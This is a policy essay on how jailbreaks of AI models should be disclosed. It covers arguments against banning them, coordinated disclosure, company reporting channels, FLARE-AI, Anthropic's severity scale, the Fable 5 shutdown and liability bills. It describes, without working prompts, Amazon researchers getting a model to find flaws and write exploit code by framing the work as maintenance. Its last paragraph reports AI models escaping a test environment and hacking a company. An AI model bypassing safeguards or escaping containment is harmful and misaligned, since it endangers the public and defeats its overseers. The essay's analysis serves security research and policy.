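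Safeguards also block lawful uses. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. A programmer who bypasses one to test their own website hurts nobody. Neither does a novelist who wants a convincing villain, or a comedian who tricks a chatbot into insulting its maker. Journalists may need a working jailbreak to check a company's safety claims, and teachers may want examples for students who will later build defences.

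These uses are a good reason not to ban jailbreaks in general. They are a weaker reason to allow a universal jailbreak, which may give the novelist and the poisoner the same access. Some of these uses also don't require full publication. A teacher can use an old jailbreak that no longer works, and a journalist can test a model privately and report the result.

House members learned a lot from April's demonstration without anyone publishing instructions, but they had to rely on researchers the government had chosen and funded. Free publication lets outsiders check what officials and developers tell the public, even when both would rather avoid an embarrassing result.

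### Who would stop work under a ban

A ban would most easily deter people who work under their own names and have something to lose, such as academics, students and employees of security companies. Anonymous hobbyists would have less to fear, and criminals would mostly carry on. A participant in a recent study made a similar point, saying that researchers publish their results while bad actors do not.

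*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the most detailed evidence of a chilling effect, in which fear of legal trouble deters people even from lawful work. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers in the US and UK about 130 projects and incidents, and with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had kept quiet about flaws they had found, leaving a stockpile that criminals or foreign governments might want. According to disclose.io's summary, *Above the Parapets*, three participants said that people had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence.

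The researchers in this study had all faced legal risk, so it cannot show how common these reactions are. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) offers rough numbers from a survey of 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of those who had received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. However, 44% of respondents said fear of threats, whether legal or from criminals, had affected what they did. The sample wasn't random, and people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to respond. Still, the two figures suggest that threats may do more to discourage future work than to suppress finished work.

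Legal threats can also change how people publish. In a US government survey cited in Lawfare, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company on disclosure. More than fifty experts warned in an open letter, reported in CircleID's *Experts Urge Support for Security Researchers* (2018), that intimidation encourages people to release unpatched flaws anonymously. A ban on jailbreak guides might therefore produce fewer careful papers and more anonymous posts.

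Other evidence suggests that the fear is less widespread. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), people who look for flaws in return for bounties ranked legal threats as their second least important challenge. They usually work with a company's permission, though, and many valued a safe harbour, a promise that the company won't take legal action against those who follow its rules. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, say that researchers now understand the long-standing legal risks better and that some have shrunk considerably.

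Even without a ban, AI researchers have some reason to avoid testing models. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* describes a paper by 23 researchers, academics and creatives who say that popular models' terms of service often prohibit good-faith testing. They want AI companies to protect such testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. A criminal offence would frighten researchers more than a suspended account, but nobody has measured how many would stop testing if there were such an offence.

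The effect on research would depend on what the law covered. A ban on posting working prompts for chemical and biological weapons would hardly affect Timm and colleagues, who already withhold theirs, but a ban on possessing jailbreaks could stop them from testing models at all. An exemption for research would help, but perhaps less than legislators expected. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) warns that universities and other employers often avoid legal risk even when the work is probably legal.

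### Working prompts and slow repairs

Critics of full disclosure can accept much of this and still ask why anyone needs to publish a ready-to-use prompt. The public can learn from a description that a safeguard is weak, and the developer can receive the prompt privately. Publishing the prompt itself mainly helps people who couldn't have worked it out themselves.

Supporters reply that companies deny flaws that outsiders can't check. In 2006 two researchers showed a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop but withheld important details. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, treated this as disclosure in name only. Karsten Nohl, who had analysed NXP's Mifare chip before the Radboud team, said that the company spent months calling the attacks purely theoretical, according to EDRi's *Dutch University sued to stop publishing research on chip technology*. Anthropic's dispute with Pliny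 the Liberator over Fable 5 was also hard for outsiders to settle from screenshots.

A trusted third party can check a jailbreak without everyone else seeing it. Timm and colleagues' arrangement for sharing their unredacted work allows this. Publishing a working prompt is easier to defend when the developer denies the problem and no independent body will test it. Even then, a prompt that produces something harmless could often prove that the problem exists. Park and Albert advise researchers to limit their demonstration code so that criminals can't easily use it on a large scale.

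Slow repairs are a harder problem for supporters of free publication. NXP said some customers would need years to replace their systems, and the security company Quarkslab has since found compatible cards in hotels across the US, Europe and India. A six-month delay was too short to replace them all. Supporters can answer that knowing about a flaw is useful even without a repair. The Dutch government tightened access to sensitive buildings immediately after Radboud's warning, and a hotel that knows its locks are weak can post a guard or buy different ones.

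This answer applies less well to jailbreaks. A hotel can protect itself, but the potential victims of a chemical attack can do little to protect themselves when they learn that a chatbot is vulnerable. The developer needs the details urgently because it can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, while the public mainly needs to know that the danger exists.

Some supporters of free research accept that researchers also have obligations. *From Encryption to Quantum Computing*, a study of information security and human rights, argues that states must recognise a right to look for flaws, but that researchers have a duty to disclose them in ways that strengthen security. Posting a dangerous jailbreak without first warning a developer who would have fixed it is hard to reconcile with that duty.

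## The case for coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers fulfill their duty to warn the developer by reporting a jailbreak privately, and they delay publication while the developer fixes it. On this view, professional norms rather than criminal law should determine when and through which channel people publish jailbreaks.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure agree with one side that a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and with the other that companies neglect flaws that nobody is allowed to publicise. The approach relies on professional penalties. A researcher who posts a dangerous prompt too early may lose bounty payments, invitations to test new models and the respect of colleagues, and a company that ignores reports may find them published.

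### From private report to public advisory

Computer security has used this procedure for decades. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a recent official description, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, on 15 July 2026 with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity bodies from the UK, the Netherlands and Japan. The document is non-binding advice for software manufacturers and online services. However, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to have a policy on receiving reports of flaws, and a US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies.

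The company starts by publishing that policy, which tells outsiders what they may test, which methods are off limits and where to send a report. Someone who finds a flaw then reports it privately, with a summary or a minimal demonstration. The agencies suggest that the company reply within two or three business days and consider accepting anonymous reports. They also want it to keep reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook or accidentally disclose them.

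Next, staff triage the flaw, checking whether it is real, whom it endangers and how urgently it needs fixing. The company then develops a fix. The agencies recommend that the company look for other flaws of the same kind and show the fix to the researcher, who can check that it works.

An embargo covers this period. The company may set the embargo's length in advance or negotiate it with the researcher, and the two can adjust it if the fix takes longer than expected. But the agencies warn that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. They add that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

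Finally, the company publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected products, the cause and the remedy, and credits the researcher. The advisory should also carry a CVE identifier, a standard reference number for a publicly known flaw. The agencies oppose "silent fixes", or repairing a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are much less likely to install an update if they don't know why they need it. This reason hardly applies to an AI model on the developer's own servers, where an update reaches everyone at once. Advisories about jailbreaks would still warn other developers and show the public how often safeguards fail.

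The agencies also advise companies to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and to offer researchers a safe harbour. In their sample wording, the company treats research that follows its policy in good faith as authorised and promises not to take legal action over it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make that authorisation known.

Some flaws need a go-between, because they affect many companies or because the researcher can't get an answer. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this job since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how it accepts reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and arranges embargoes that end in published advisories. Because CERT/CC also knows about the flaw, no single company can keep it secret.

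The procedure depends on someone having time to read the reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing from disclose.io, covered the July guidance alongside news that AI was producing more disclosures than software maintainers could handle. Anthropic, which reports flaws in other organisations' software, says it tries to pace its submissions to what maintainers can absorb. A public channel for reporting jailbreaks could also receive more reports than its staff can handle.

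### How AI companies handle jailbreak reports

Several AI companies run disclosure programmes for conventional security flaws, such as ones that expose customers' data. Far fewer want to hear about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the following arrangements in August 2026:

| Developer | Where an outsider can send a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
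| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open channel, unpaid | The finder may publish once both sides agree on timing, and may tell other developers |
| OpenAI, for the same four types of weapon | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | An NDA covers prompts, replies, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
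| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | General safety email address | No reported commitment to respond |
| Meta | No dedicated route reported | Its disclosure rules exclude jailbreaks |

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the NDAs for the weapons bounties stop participants from telling governments as well as from posting publicly, and leave it unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. People who won't sign have no safe official way to report a weapons jailbreak. Anthropic gave the public an email address for safety reports when it opened an invitation-only jailbreak bounty in 2024. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, in their experience, a report often gets attention only if the sender knows someone on the right team.

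Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A successful weapons jailbreak produces a dangerous prompt and a dangerous answer, and a bounty programme encourages people to create both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful answers. They object to agreements that never expire and make no exception for governments or other affected developers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

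Anthropic's terms for other kinds of flaw are much closer to the traditional norm. In its bounty for conventional security flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. When its staff find a flaw in someone else's software, Anthropic generally aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it is not, or after a patch comes out. A weapons jailbreak may justify a longer wait than a software flaw, but that doesn't explain why the wait should be indefinite.

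The developers also grade the jailbreaks they receive, often against criteria that the researcher can't see. They have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute the seriousness of findings even from FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and decide on their own when to make repairs. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings them more money and credit. An independent grader would help with both biases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an outside expert and having the company publish how often it overrules that expert.

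Barton-Cooper sent his report to the address xAI's bounty page gives for model problems, but received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general.

Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because, in its view, repairing them takes long-term work. It prefers to collect complaints inside its products. The slowness of repairs is a fair reason not to promise a quick fix for every report, but a weaker reason not to accept reports, because a developer that can't fix a jailbreak soon may still want to watch for it or limit what the model can do. The feedback button is also a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they could mark a reply as unsafe but couldn't explain the method that had produced it, and they got no acknowledgement.

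Companies may also stay silent because they fear liability, a reason they are less likely to give publicly. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the record could later "help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this fear may explain some of the silence, though they have no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a report.

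They also suspect that outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons. Anthropic set up the cyber channel after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. If they are right, a professional norm advanced partly because a government intervened, which counts against the hope that norms alone will be enough.

### From safe harbour to FLARE-AI

Researchers have been trying to build a better system since at least 2024, when 23 researchers, academics and creatives published the safe harbour paper led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked companies not to suspend testers' accounts. This matters for jailbreaks because a tester who loses an account can no longer study the model. A safe harbour protects testers while they look for flaws, but it doesn't establish where they should report them.

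Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) recall in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that they and others argued for extending coordinated disclosure from security flaws to safety problems, then tried out their ideas with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON. A 2024 workshop led to a further paper, which Longpre and others published in 2025. Participants in the workshop called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

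FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an attempt to build that infrastructure. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and groups that record AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The 12 systems had little in common. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine provided for public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many forms had a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, which developers need to know to reproduce the problem. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already disclosed the problem publicly or was about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding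 what to handle first. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on sexual images of children. Possessing such an image can be a crime, so a researcher who attaches one as evidence that a jailbreak works may break the law. FLARE-AI includes a question about such images at the start and sends anyone reporting them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material.

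It also asks at the start whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases that the flaw seems to affect. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone who wants to steal unpatched jailbreaks.

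CERT/CC is one possible recipient of reports, through VINCE, its platform for coordinating the response to software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists will review the reports and, where they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers. For a jailbreak that works on several models, this would bring in an organisation with long experience of flaws that affect several products.

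When the system launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Even with a better form, developers may not read the reports they receive.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would verify submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how long each developer took to fix the problem. These figures would put pressure on slow companies without giving anyone a working prompt.

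The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would give much of this work to the US government. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other developers' models and authorise public disclosure. A government body could get more attention than a non-profit, but letting officials decide what becomes public moves disclosure away from a professional norm and towards China's system. Researchers might also hesitate to give new hacking techniques to an intelligence agency.

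### Anthropic's severity scale

Whoever receives jailbreak reports has to decide which ones are urgent. For software flaws, companies often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates them from 0 to 10. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which adapts the idea to jailbreaks that help with hacking. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies helping to develop it. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

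A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes: capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The score for capability gain falls if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponisation depends partly on how much skill with AI models the attacker needs.

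The reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the reviewer records CJS-0 regardless of the total. Otherwise, the reviewer may raise the provisional level, for example if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or if an attacker could combine it with another flaw, but may not lower it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale: CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for a prompt that produces a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials.

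Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the rules work together. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the flaw. Nothing else could find Log4Shell then, so the capability gain would have been high. If the technique had found only that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but the reviewer could still have raised the final level because the software was so widely used. Posting the technique online would have taken discoverability from its minimum to its maximum, and might have raised the jailbreak a level. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the reviewer does not assess discoverability.

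Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score because more attackers can then use the technique, even though the model hasn't changed. But a jailbreak that is very easy to find gets the full score even before anyone publishes it. This suggests basing the length of an embargo on how hard the jailbreak is to find, since secrecy delays attackers only briefly when others will find the trick within days, and much longer when it took a specialist months to develop.

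The discoverability axis could also discourage confidential reporting. A jailbreak that a researcher reports confidentially may score lower than an identical one posted on social media. If a developer fixed the highest-scoring jailbreaks first, researchers who reported confidentially would wait longer for a fix, and impatient ones would have a reason to publish. Developers could avoid this by ignoring discoverability when they decide how soon to fix a confidentially reported jailbreak.

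Other scales weigh different factors. Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 using a formula set out in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable, so a jailbreak gets half a point if it works on one of five developers' models and two and a half if it works on all five. The formula does not account for whether the jailbreak is public. One of the four axes CNAS proposes distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt. Anthropic's draft gives both the top score for discoverability, so that score does not separate a research paper from a prompt that anyone can paste.

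Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's proposal but warns against relying on a severity score alone. The same jailbreak matters far more if the model can operate a company's computer systems than if it only answers customers' questions. Software security had a similar problem with scores that ignored context, and CISA has stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber would also move the scale to an independent standards group, because people may not trust companies to maintain a scale that rates their own products.

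### Where jailbreaks strain the model

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies, and each company has to fix its own. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an information-sharing agreement. CISA and its partners warn that notifying every developer also makes a leak more likely. If one developer needs a week and another needs six months, somebody has to decide which timetable to follow.

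Repairs may also be incomplete. According to Resilient Cyber, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed the effectiveness of Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. But that repair still fails to block a small share of attempts, so an attacker who can rephrase a request and try again may succeed. Resilient Cyber also cites a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. An embargo that lasted until the repair was perfect might therefore never end. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, while the full prompt stays secret.

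Coordinated disclosure is even harder for open-weight models. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models for the MLCommons benchmark, so they couldn't wait for a fix that would make everything safe to release. Instead, they decided separately how to handle each kind of result. They published each model's overall grade and how much less safe it became under attack, but combined the results of all eight models when reporting on particular types of harm. Reporting that unsafe replies rose from about 11% to 19% under attack informs the public without helping anyone carry out an attack.

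They plan to publish more detail as their measurements improve, but not for every type of harm. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect to keep combining the models' results. For child sexual exploitation, they hope to report on each model separately, because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to abuse. Withholding a benchmark's prompts also prevents developers from training their models to pass it.

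The last difficulty is that some people will ignore the norm. Someone who posts jailbreaks for fame may not care what security professionals think, and someone who trains terrorists certainly won't. Better disclosure channels could win over some of the others. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that the NDA would silence them and that they would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings. One said the work matched their interests but called an NDA "a lot to ask". Shorter secrecy terms and reliable payment might persuade such people to take part, though nobody knows how many.

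Companies can also ignore the norm. The threat of publication often makes software companies act, but a responsible researcher will not want to publish a jailbreak for chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper eventually said publicly that xAI had not replied, without revealing the method. This embarrassed the company but did not oblige it to reply.

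## The case for regulating AI developers instead

A law could require developers to respond to reports that they can ignore under professional norms. Some people would go much further and hold developers responsible for what happens when somebody jailbreaks their models. They see little point in restricting guides that anyone can copy when a few known companies decide how well to protect powerful models and when to release them.

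The US government acted on a similar idea in June 2026. After hearing of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, it restricted the model and took no action against the people who found the jailbreak.

### Who should bear the duty

The practical argument is that developers can do more than publishers, whose only option is to keep quiet. That achieves little if someone else finds the same jailbreak. A developer can strengthen its classifiers, limit who gets access, watch for misuse and delay a release until the safeguards improve. FAR.AI estimated that some leading models were far cheaper to jailbreak than others. This suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, and a ban on guides would not narrow the gap between models.

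Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argued in a statement to the US Senate that the duty to prevent malicious harm should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims. A person who poisons a reservoir with a chatbot's help is unlikely to have the money to compensate the victims. But a court may decide that the developer owes nothing because the poisoner's deliberate act, or an alteration to the model, broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

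LawAI therefore recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. This would give developers a strong reason to hold back models they couldn't protect against jailbreaks. For lesser harms, an ordinary negligence rule seems fairer, because nobody knows how to stop every jailbreak and a developer would be liable only if its safeguards were unreasonable.

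Legislators could regulate developers and still punish criminals who misuse AI and people who coach terrorists in jailbreaking. The case for regulating developers instead of restricting guides also depends on the claim that restrictions would achieve too little to justify their drawbacks.

### How a private report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not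 objected.

On 10 June, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed Fable's restrictions. Anthropic disputed this and told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. An early report, The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, treated the post as the cause of the US government's order two days later.

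Later reporting traced the order to unpublished research by Amazon. Its researchers had induced Fable to identify software flaws by presenting the work as routine maintenance. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

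At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

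A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

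The difference between the X post and the Amazon research matters for the argument about regulating guides. If the later reporting is right, Amazon had published nothing, so a ban on publishing jailbreaks would have made no difference.

### The dispute over the danger

The government feared that hostile actors could use a jailbreak to access the hacking abilities that Fable shares with Mythos. An official told Axios that no other company's model posed the same threat, because none had reached Mythos's level. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Their evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

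Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of those flaws. If that is right, the jailbreak would probably rank at the bottom of the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

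The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. Her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Officials could fairly reply that such a test doesn't show what the same method would have revealed in unfamiliar software. Although that was a good reason to investigate quickly, it was a poor reason to give the company only 90 minutes.

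Moussouris also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and check that the repairs work, so blocking such requests makes the model worse at defence. Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they accidentally covered the reporting of flaws and the response to attacks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling on the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

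Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June, but ten days later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards first. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

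The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could stop it. But it also hinders harmless coding work, as Moussouris predicted. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes the work to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The classifier therefore did little to stop an attacker from finding those flaws, although it may make the technique less useful for finding harder ones.

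The episode gives some support to regulating developers. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards within three weeks once it had to, and nobody needed to track down copies of a guide. But the government had not said in advance what standard a model must meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told them the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress did not write the export laws for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

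### Reporting, hiding and publishing after Fable 5

If a jailbreak can take a product off the market, a competitor has a reason to look for one and report it to the government instead of the developer. Amazon is a poor example because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, but other companies have no such stake. Officials could reduce the temptation if, before acting, they checked whether a competitor's models do the same thing, a check Anthropic made afterwards.

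The developer has a reason to hide the problem. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed to go public when it lost its best model. Another company in that position might test less or avoid writing down its findings. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government.

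Asking for independent advice also became riskier. A source familiar with the administration's thinking described Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", even though she had helped the Pentagon create its bug bounty and served on government advisory boards. A developer that expects such attacks may choose reviewers for their politics or skip independent review.

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic publicly promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards and give them early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. These promises are voluntary. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or hostile forces exploit them. A legal duty to report, with heavier penalties for concealment than for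 an honest failure, would give companies less reason to hide jailbreaks.

Independent researchers gain some influence over developers that ignore them, since they can now threaten to go to the government. But many of these researchers use the models in their own work. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and others regretted never getting to use Fable. A researcher who expects a report to take a useful tool away from thousands of colleagues may not send it.

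Publishing a jailbreak becomes more tempting for anyone who wants attention or wishes to hurt the developer. A post that once earned admiration on X might now get a rival's product withdrawn or affect the rival's share price. A criminal could also demand money for keeping a jailbreak secret. These incentives would be much weaker if the government acted only on jailbreaks that provide serious uplift and gave developers a reasonable time to fix them.

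Developers can also avoid trouble by making their models less capable. Security experts told Axios that companies might remove abilities that defenders already rely on. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, thought the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a government clearinghouse for security flaws, which Axios expected would also assess jailbreak reports. The clearinghouse could help officials tell minor findings from dangerous ones, if it can attract enough skilled staff.

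### Bills on developers' duties

Congress has considered several bills that would put legal pressure on AI developers. Some would make companies pay for harm after it happens, and others would let the government intervene before or while it happens.

The Hawley–Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the main terms. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

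The word "reasonable" means that a developer would not automatically be liable because someone had jailbroken its agent, though a court would have to decide how much protection was enough. Leaving easy, well-known jailbreaks unfixed for months would be strong evidence against the developer. The bill faces political resistance, since Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

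Two other bills would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The attorney general, states and private individuals could sue developers over defective designs or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third-party suits matter for jailbreaks because the victim of an attack has often never used the model.

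In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), lawyer Ryan Clarkson blames "complete political gridlock" for the lack of new rules. Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can fill much of the gap. But if an attacker deliberately defeated the safeguards, the plaintiff would still face the problem of the broken causal chain that LawAI describes.

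Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, the bill sets thresholds of $500 million in annual AI revenue and $100 million of computing power for training a model. Developers would have to keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so.

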